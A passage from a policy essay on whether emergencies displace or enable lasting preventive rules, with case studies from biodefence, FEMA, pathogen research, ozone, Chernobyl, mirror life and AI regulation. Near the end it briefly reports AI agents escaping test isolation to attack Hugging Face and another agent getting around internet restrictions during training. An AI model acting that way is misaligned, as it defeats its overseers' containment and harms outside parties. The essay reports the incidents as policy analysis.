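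Both findings could be correct, because the survey told people what each governor had spent, while real voters seldom hear about a drainage project that worked. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters cannot reward spending they don't know about, and cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. On either account, politicians have little to gain from preparedness before an emergency begins. Much of the neglect would therefore have happened without an emergency, and campaigners might reduce it by publicising a government's record on prevention.

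### Smallpox and the biodefence years

The attacks of 2001 led to a much larger experiment in emergency spending. Smallpox had been extinct in nature for over two decades, but the American government feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have kept the virus. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination campaign. The first stage was to cover about half a million hospital and public health workers who would deal with the earliest cases, and the second was to cover up to 10 million other health workers and emergency staff.

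Smallpox vaccination of civilians began in January 2003. By the end of the year fewer than 40,000 had taken the vaccine, under a tenth of the first target. The vaccine occasionally causes serious harm, and reports of heart inflammation in March frightened volunteers. Congress did not pass a compensation scheme until April, by which time American troops had reached Baghdad and nobody had found smallpox there.

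Local health departments had to screen volunteers, run clinics and check for side effects, largely with their existing staff. In an early 2003 survey by the National Association of County and City Health Officials, most departments reported that the campaign had set back their other preparations for bioterrorism, and some said it had also delayed ordinary services. These are self-reports, made while the departments were asking for more federal money, and they do not show how many people fell ill as a result.

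Still, the emergency almost certainly caused this diversion. No health department would have organised mass vaccination against an eradicated disease without a warning from the White House. An Institute of Medicine committee that advised CDC during the campaign urged the agency to treat smallpox as one part of general preparedness, which would have limited the harm. The diversion was also brief, because the campaign had largely stopped by the summer.

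Defenders of biodefence spending can reply that the rest of the money built capacity useful against any disease. A laboratory that can test suspicious powder for anthrax can also test a swab for influenza, and an epidemiologist hired to detect an attack can trace a measles outbreak. Trust for America's Health (2024) claims that most states would not have their emergency health systems without the preparedness grants, and that two decades of funding sped up the response to Covid. HuffPost credits the same funding for the response to H1N1 in 2009.

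The claim is plausible, but both sources argue for more funding, and neither compares places with and without the grants, which would be difficult because every state received them. Money to defend against one feared weapon can buy things with little other use, such as stocks of smallpox vaccine, although some of those stocks later helped against mpox. Most of the general capacity limits an outbreak after it begins but does nothing to stop someone from releasing a pathogen.

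Legislation from this period lasted longer than the smallpox campaign. Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006, building on earlier law, and has renewed it twice (Big Cities Health Coalition, 2023). "All-hazards" means preparations should work against natural outbreaks and other disasters as well as attacks. Despite the resources the smallpox campaign took, public health probably had more standing capacity by 2010 than it would have had without the alarm of 2001.

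### Moving the Federal Emergency Management Agency

Work on natural disasters seems to have fared worse. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Total preparedness spending, including a new programme of grants to fire departments, mostly for terrorism, rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person. Some of the equipment those grants bought would help in responding to a flood but would not prevent flooding.

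The government also reorganised the agencies responsible for disaster preparedness. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was independent until March 2003, when it became one of 22 agencies in the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism. Another office in the department took over grants for state and local preparedness. In July 2005 the department's secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work.

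Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooding most of New Orleans and killing well over 1,000 people. Federal help was slow. Critics blamed FEMA's reorganisation for separating the people who planned for disasters from those who responded to them, and for driving out experienced staff. FEMA had run an exercise in 2004 about a hurricane flooding New Orleans, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up work.

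Some of what went wrong had nothing to do with terrorism. Flood walls failed because engineers had designed them badly years before the attacks. The Bush administration had proposed ending Project Impact, FEMA's programme for helping towns reduce disaster damage, in February 2001, seven months before the attacks. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and it drew much less criticism for its response to four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was part of the new department.

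Earlier disasters had also pushed the government towards relief. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that criticism after Hurricane Andrew and the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake had focused on failures to help victims afterwards. Officials who want to avoid such criticism will improve relief before they improve prevention. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the election cycle ending in 1988 to $37.42 in the cycle ending in 1996, well before the terrorism emergency.

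The reorganisation therefore probably made the response to Katrina worse, but New Orleans would have been badly protected even without it. Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA only after the hurricane, in 2006, and limited the secretary's power to take it away again. The change that the 2001 emergency had brought lasted about three years.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

The American government has also used emergency measures to prevent laboratories from causing a catastrophe. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties in order to study it. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka disclosed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu studies. The research was meant to help prevent a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident could start one.

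In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents. CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

The pause led to a standing framework for reviewing such proposals, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in December 2017 after an advisory board had studied the risks and benefits for about two years. NIH then lifted the pause. A temporary ban could likewise have given the regulator in the opening example time to finish its licensing law. But the framework relied on funding agencies to refer projects, and they referred only a handful over the next few years. Scientists' resistance and vague definitions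 probably weakened the framework more than the pause did, since the rules before 2014 had been even weaker.

Covid renewed the alarm because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In May 2024 the White House published a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". He gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy, but the replacement took almost fifteen months.

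The United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, was the policy in force by late 2026. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier rules, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Its main provisions are:

- The government will not fund research in seven categories, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity, if the result could seriously harm society.
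- Research that might fall into those categories needs approval from the institution and from an independent federal review body.
- Institutions must check all their life sciences research, because the rules no longer depend mainly on a list of pathogens.
- Violators can lose their funding and may be ineligible for new federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

Agencies had up to 120 days, until the second half of November, to issue detailed guidance. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent catastrophes. Some of the suspended work concerns antibodies and does not directly involve pathogens.

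Scientists disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. But the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban on experiments like the bird flu work and on "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image molecules. He also likes the case-by-case review of doubtful projects, since no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment.

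The 2025 order resembles the displacement that critics describe more closely than the 2014 pause does. The government set aside a finished oversight policy in favour of a suspension and a deadline, which it then missed by more than ten months. However, a new president might have rewritten his predecessor's policy even without any alarm. The replacement policy is also meant to be permanent, and its independent reviewers should be less tempted to approve projects too readily than the agencies that fund them. The alarm clearly caused the suspensions and probably contributed to the delay, but it may still lead to stronger oversight than would otherwise have existed.

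None of these measures is a statute, so any president can replace them, and they act mainly through federal funding. These weaknesses predate the alarm over Covid. Extending the measures fully to privately funded laboratories would require legislation from Congress, which the administration has proposed. A licensing law would be harder to suspend than the current measures, though it would also be harder to pass.

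### What Covid-19 left behind

Covid led to at least two international institutions intended to outlast it. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began work in 2022. It gives poorer countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, slow work that emergency money tends not to fund. By the end of 2024 it had awarded about $885 million. The World Bank and WHO had estimated in 2022 that such work needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding.

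The next emergency can also divert the fund's money. About $129 million of its early awards went to countries affected by mpox in 2024, after WHO had declared an international emergency. Some of this paid for laboratories and surveillance that would remain useful, but the money was no longer available for countries without an outbreak. Even so, the fund would probably not exist without Covid. Governments had known about the gaps for years, so the fund's small size seems to result from ordinary neglect rather than from the emergency.

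The other institution is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. WHO member states adopted it on 20 May 2025, more than three years after agreeing to negotiate it and a year after their original deadline. It is not yet in force. States postponed its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

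The annex is supposed to set up an exchange in which countries that find a dangerous new pathogen quickly share samples and genetic sequences with the rest of the world, and companies that use the system supply vaccines, tests and treatments in return. The agreement sets a target of 20 percent of participating manufacturers' production during a pandemic, with at least half of it donated and the rest sold at affordable prices.

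Countries disagree about how firmly to bind the companies. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want to let people use the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence and owed something for it. They might share the information needed to make a vaccine and again be among the last to receive it. But strict conditions could also do harm if they made researchers wait for permission while an outbreak spread.

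Negotiators were due to finish the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but they asked for up to another year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports. The July and September meetings also ended without consensus. The ninth meeting closed on 13 November with what member states called "significant progress", and three more sessions are due in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May 2027.

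Some participants worry that governments are losing interest. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that delay was dangerous. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that WHO's director-general urged states to finish the work when the November meeting opened, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo. But several delegations told Ramakrishnan after the September talks that there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

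The emergency probably did not cause this delay. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines, and states took until 2011 to agree on a sharing system for influenza alone. Covid deepened the mistrust, because rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, but it also made a wider system politically possible, and states would probably not be negotiating the annex without it.

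## How alarm has led to lasting preventive rules

The Pandemic Agreement is still not in force almost seven years after Covid appeared, but other alarms have led to permanent rules, some of which have lasted decades. These cases are the best evidence for the rival claim, that alarm makes prevention politically possible. In most of them, people had done much of the slow work before the alarm.

### Policy windows and focusing events

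In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. Attention moves from problem to problem, specialists work on solutions, and elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians want. A policy window opens when all three come together. Even a small political change can be enough to open one, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the example of a newly appointed judge.

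Solutions often have to exist before anyone in power wants them, because attention tends to move on before officials can write a proposal from scratch. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). According to The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can close because the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, or nobody can agree on a single proposal.

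On this account, the effect of the campaigner's warning depends on how far the regulator has got in drafting the licensing law. If the draft is nearly finished, the alarm may help it win the votes it lacks. If the regulator has just started, ministers will probably lose interest before there is a text to vote on. A decree may then be the only measure ready in time, and it could displace the law.

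Thomas Birkland studied disasters that create openings for new policy, which he called focusing events. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil along the Alaskan coast. Congress had been arguing about oil spill legislation for 14 years, and Birkland credits public anger at the visible damage with ending the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. Among other measures to address spills, it gradually banned single-hulled tankers from American waters to prevent them.

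The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the intangible damage and the already polarised politics of nuclear power. Even so, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within the year. The institute still inspects plants, but a count of new laws would miss it.

Birkland (2018) thinks Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad. A forecast of catastrophe fits Birkland's own definition poorly, because there is no sudden event and nobody can point to the victims.

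### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. This quick measure may have delayed a broader one, since spray cans were the use people knew about, and public interest faded after the ban. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting other uses, but it did not adopt the proposal. The change of president in 1981 could explain that equally well.

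The alarm of the 1970s also led to slower work. In March 1977 the UN Environment Programme convened experts from 32 countries to plan research and monitoring, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. That year Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick, the chief American negotiator, points out that the law did not require proof.

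International talks produced the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed states to cooperate on research but required no cuts, because they disagreed about which controls to adopt. At the last moment, the United States and its allies added a resolution calling for a binding protocol by 1987. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, reports that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic about it.

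Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. They had the earlier figures because the station had measured ozone routinely for decades. Benedick recalls that Britain, which opposed strict CFC controls, stopped funding the mission that year, and that an American chemical industry association took over because its members wanted the question settled.

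Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and states signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of the CFCs in 1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply.

These cuts were too small. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so they keep accumulating unless emissions fall by much more than half. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too, and that CFCs and halons had caused the hole. Scientists also found that stabilising chlorine at its existing level of three parts per billion would make the hole permanent, and that chlorine would have to fall back to about two for the hole to close.

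The protocol had a procedure for dealing with such findings. Article 6 required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, drawing on reports from expert panels. The parties could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which bound every party, including those that voted against it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals has since grown from 8 to more than 90, although adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

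### How much did the hole matter?

According to Earth Magazine, efforts to regulate CFC production made little progress until the ozone hole was discovered. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) also begins its account of the Montreal Protocol with the hole, which it says scientists blamed on CFCs as early as 1985. On this reading, the frightening discovery led to regulation after a decade in which theory alone had achieved little.

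Benedick describes the negotiations differently. Most scientists at the time considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss at middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. In his view, governments accepted real costs to prevent a harm that was still theoretical. He has also written that states signed the treaty before CFCs' role in the hole was proven, and strengthened it quickly after the proof came.

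Benedick is right that the discovery of the ozone hole did not put the treaty on states' agenda, because they had set the 1987 target before the hole became public. But delegates could agree that the hole proved nothing and still fear what it meant, and Benedick, as a negotiator, has a reason to emphasise diplomacy. The hole probably made the 1987 cuts somewhat deeper, and explaining it made the later ones much deeper.

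Other explanations do not depend on the ozone hole. A lawsuit under the 1977 law had put EPA on a court-approved timetable to decide whether to regulate CFCs, and American companies did not want to face national rules that their foreign competitors escaped. About 500 producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the formal talks. Falkner (2005) describes how large chemical firms first opposed a binding agreement, later supported it, and then competed to sell substitutes. According to the National Security Archive, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also influenced the cabinet, and Reagan wrote guidance for the negotiators by hand.

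The campaign for the treaty made little use of emergency framing. Benedick says that environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic language, and that he insisted his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use exaggerations against it. The opponents damaged their own case by suggesting that people could wear hats and sunglasses. He contrasts this with climate campaigners, whose exaggeration after the hot summer of 1988 he blames for an industry backlash. The comparison is unfair to them because fossil fuels are far harder to replace than CFCs. Still, the ozone case shows that a grave warning about a distant harm can lead to strict rules without claiming that disaster is imminent.

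### After Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

States adopted two treaties five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Early Notification Convention requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border and affect their safety. It came into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Assistance Convention, which sets out how states request and offer help, took effect in February 1987, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

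Diplomats worked this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. Governments had been content to leave these guidelines voluntary. The accident gave governments a reason to turn the guidelines into law, as Kingdon would expect.

Neither treaty makes an accident less likely. IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions* calls them the basis of the international framework for emergency preparedness and response. They fixed the failure exposed in April and required little of the states that signed. The Early Notification Convention now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, but it lets the state where the accident happened judge whether the release matters to other states.

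The preventive treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took much longer. States adopted it in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. It requires each party to have a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The parties also report on their own safety and review one another's reports at meetings no more than three years apart.

| Agreement | Time from alarm to adoption | Main duty | How the parties can tighten it |
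|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 conventions | 5 months | Report accidents; follow a procedure for assistance | Amendment, binding only states that accept it |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months from the report of the hole | Cut the use of named chemicals by fixed dates | Two-thirds vote on existing chemicals, binding everyone |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | License and regulate nuclear plants | Amendment, binding only states that accept it |

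Eight years is close to the average for an OSHA standard, so the accident does not seem to have made preventive rulemaking unusually fast. The quick treaties may have slowed it by making governments feel they had responded. A more likely reason for the delay is that states with large nuclear industries did not want outsiders setting their safety standards. Worry about Soviet-designed reactors also grew after the Cold War, when Western experts could inspect them, and this gave the talks new momentum in 1991. Chernobyl was therefore only one cause of the 1994 treaty.

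The extra years made the treaty broader but not much stronger. Its preamble, reproduced in the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state where a plant stands. Under the treaty, states are to shut down plants they cannot make safe, but they may consider energy needs and economic effects when choosing the date. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

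Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, yet in 2011 its nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Fukushima accident that March led Japan to set up an independent regulator in 2012, but it did not lead to a change in the treaty. Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring stricter designs for new plants and improvements to old ones. The parties could not agree on it in 2015 and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

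### Mirror life

People who warn about mirror life have no accident or measured damage to point to. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of such molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules and could reproduce.

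In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that few existing antibiotics would work, and that protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had once hoped to make such organisms but changed their minds while analysing the risks.

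Those who warned about mirror life thought the capability to create it was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The warning presents the danger as grave and preventable but not imminent, so it does not use an emergency frame and is closer to what Corry calls riskification.

The response was quick for a danger so far away:

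- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said that they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, as ECOticias reports.
- In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur hosted the first international conference on the risks, in Paris.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and experts convened by the British government advised preventing mirror organisms that can replicate, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*.
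- In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended agreeing on red lines and, in a brief that UNU hosts, setting policy well before the technology becomes feasible.
- In July 2026 the White House policy on dangerous pathogen research barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

Only the last of these steps is a government rule. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions the creation of mirror organisms only in a note to one of its seven prohibited categories. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Institutions without federal funding do not have to comply, but they may lose future eligibility if they don't. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance, not the 120 days that 虎嗅网 reported.

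By September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet. Participants in a National Academies workshop on the subject held differing views and lacked much of the evidence needed to assess the threat. Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps to prohibit. Some would prohibit making mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. A ban that covers only complete organisms could take effect too late, but a ban on much earlier steps could block useful drugs.

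The quick response is also less impressive than it looks, because people have given up very little by holding back. WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria that chemists could not get in other ways. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning knew of nobody actively trying to make one, although Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* says that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Restraint will only really be tested if a company or government has something to gain from crossing a red line.

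WHO calls the years before the technology exists a "window of opportunity", but Kingdon's policy windows depend on attention, which could disappear long before the decade is over. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which might prepare the way for government action. That order is reasonable when there is time, but the voluntary steps could become placebo policy if governments use them as a reason to postpone legislation.

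### Making a rule outlast the alarm

Drafts written in advance helped in nearly every case where alarm led quickly to law. Congress had years of oil spill bills, the ozone negotiators had rival proposals left over from Vienna, and the IAEA had its guidelines. The Carnegie Endowment thinks regulating the key technologies for mirror life will need further discussion, so legislators alarmed by an experiment next year would have little ready to adopt.

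A draft prepared in advance may still be a bad one. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. The alarm favored whoever had a text ready, whether or not that text would have prevented the attacks. This gives supporters of a licensing law an extra reason to finish their draft early, because otherwise someone else's will be available.

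Fixed review dates worked much better for ozone than for nuclear safety. Both treaties bring the parties back every few years, but the parties can vote to tighten binding limits at the ozone meetings, while at the nuclear safety meetings they can only question and criticise one another. Japan attended such meetings for years without separating its nuclear regulator from the ministry. A review clause is therefore most useful if the reviewers can change the rule. Reviews also need something to measure. According to a Homeland Security Newswire summary of a strategy from the research organisation RAND, mirror life would give few reliable early warnings, and it might already be too late by the time of the first successful experiment. Reviewers of mirror-life rules would have to watch the precursor technologies instead.

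Lasting rules also need an organization that keeps working when attention fades. The ozone treaty has a secretariat, expert panels and a fund that helps poorer countries switch chemicals. The IAEA was almost thirty years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and could take on the new conventions at once. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required states to create a powerful new body at the height of the alarm, which was much harder. The scientists who warned of mirror life now work through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which can commission a workshop, as it did from the National Academies, but can't refuse anyone a licence.

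In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that governments use emergencies to persuade people that there is no time to think. She replies that people can think beforehand and make the results habitual. Her examples include cardiopulmonary resuscitation, mutual aid agreements among Canadian farming communities, and Switzerland's network of shelters. Someone trained in resuscitation can act within seconds because doctors have already argued about what works. She sees the constitutional requirement that Congress declare war as a similar procedure, which makes leaders deliberate when they are most tempted not to.

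The nuclear conventions support her to some extent, since the IAEA regularly holds exercises in which states practise notifying one another and asking for help. The new American pathogen policy also plans for emergencies. During a declared public health emergency, officials may request a faster review of research needed for the response, but the review still takes place. Rehearsal has limits, though, as FEMA's exercise before Hurricane Katrina showed. And if nobody could contain mirror life after its release, a rehearsed response would be much less useful than a procedure that stopped the experiment.

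Automatic expiry can easily fail to keep emergency powers temporary, as the American record shows. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. To do so, the president needs to do little more than notify Congress and publish a notice in the *Federal Register*. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. By the mid-2020s more than 40 national emergencies were in force, most of them the legal basis for economic sanctions.

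The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, which it has hardly ever done. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. It voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The Covid emergency did end this way in April 2023, but only because President Biden agreed to sign the resolution. An expiry rule would work better if emergencies ended unless the legislature voted to renew them.

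Expiry dates would not guarantee careful decisions. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act were due to expire in 2005 unless Congress acted. Congress made most of them permanent and kept extending the rest until the last ones lapsed in 2020.

An expiry date can also damage prevention when legislators attach it to the preventive rule itself. American law requires exporters to get licences for some goods that could help other countries build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The statute behind this system expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the licensing rules in force, and he and his successors renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

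## Artificial intelligence: emergency claims and regulation, 2023 to 2026

The treaties on ozone and nuclear accidents came quickly partly because people had prepared texts before the alarm. When warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) reached a wide public in 2023, the European Union was already negotiating an AI law that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The US Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. Since then, people have presented AI as an emergency in at least three ways and have wanted different things from governments.

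### Three frames

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for permanent measures, including new regulators, audits and liability for harm. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and company heads, saying that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, along with risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

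Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, classify that sentence as a threat-based attempt at securitisation. Unlike the pause letter, however, the sentence is a warning without an emergency frame, because it contains no date and no call for an exceptional measure.

Other people present AI as a race that their nation must win. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). OpenAI argued against state AI laws, saying they could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

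The newest frame presents AI incidents as emergencies already under way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI cited this incident when it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. This frame comes closest to what Maloy means by an emergency, since the harm had begun and somebody had to contain it.

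In July 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, both warned the Senate of grave threats to national security within two or three years and argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri reads this as encouraging acceleration instead of regulation, but in the same testimony Amodei asked for a system to test and audit powerful models.

### How a race can weaken rules

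Abiri calls the policy he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice". A state gives up safety oversight so that its companies can build powerful AI first, and expects to write the rules afterwards from a position of strength. He argues that this makes sense only under three assumptions:

1. The leading country keeps its lead long enough to use it.
2. Removing regulation speeds up its companies substantially.
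3. The lead adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Against the third, he expects that an unregulated race would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would endanger the country that won it.

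His case against a durable lead is weaker than it looks from the figures. Test scores can converge while one country keeps far more computing power. A lead of a few months might also be decisive if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, relied on that possibility in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States must win, partly because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would give it time to make its systems safe.

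Critics who apply Sears's theory to the essay doubt that a government would spend its lead on safety, because officials who think national survival depends on being first will find it hard to believe they are far enough ahead to slow down. They note that American leaders feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when none existed, and that the Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb programme had failed. The critics also object that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with hardly any argument. But rivals would have to agree to a pause and be able to check that the others were complying. The critics' examples show that races are hard to stop, which is a problem for a pause as well as for Aschenbrenner's plan.

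Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a more qualified answer. They searched 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations, independent experts and the press for threat language (such as military terms) and risk language (such as regulation), much as Morsut and Rhinard did with climate documents. Two official documents differed sharply:

| Share of all coded passages | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
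|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

A commission on national security would naturally write more about armies, so the comparison mostly shows that institutions frame AI to suit their jobs. The threat texts also came mainly from President Trump's first term and the risk texts from Biden's, and the researchers could not separate the influence of party from that of institution.

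More usefully, they argue that a government that sees AI-designed pathogens as a threat to its own country may require safeguards that protect everyone. Making companies guard their models against Chinese spies, for example, also keeps those models from terrorists. As in Sears's theory, much depends on whether officials are more afraid of the technology or of the rival, but fear of the technology can make national security an argument for regulation. The researchers still prefer to handle AI through ordinary risk management and conventional politics, and they note that many proposed measures, such as reporting test results, are routine in aviation and medicine.

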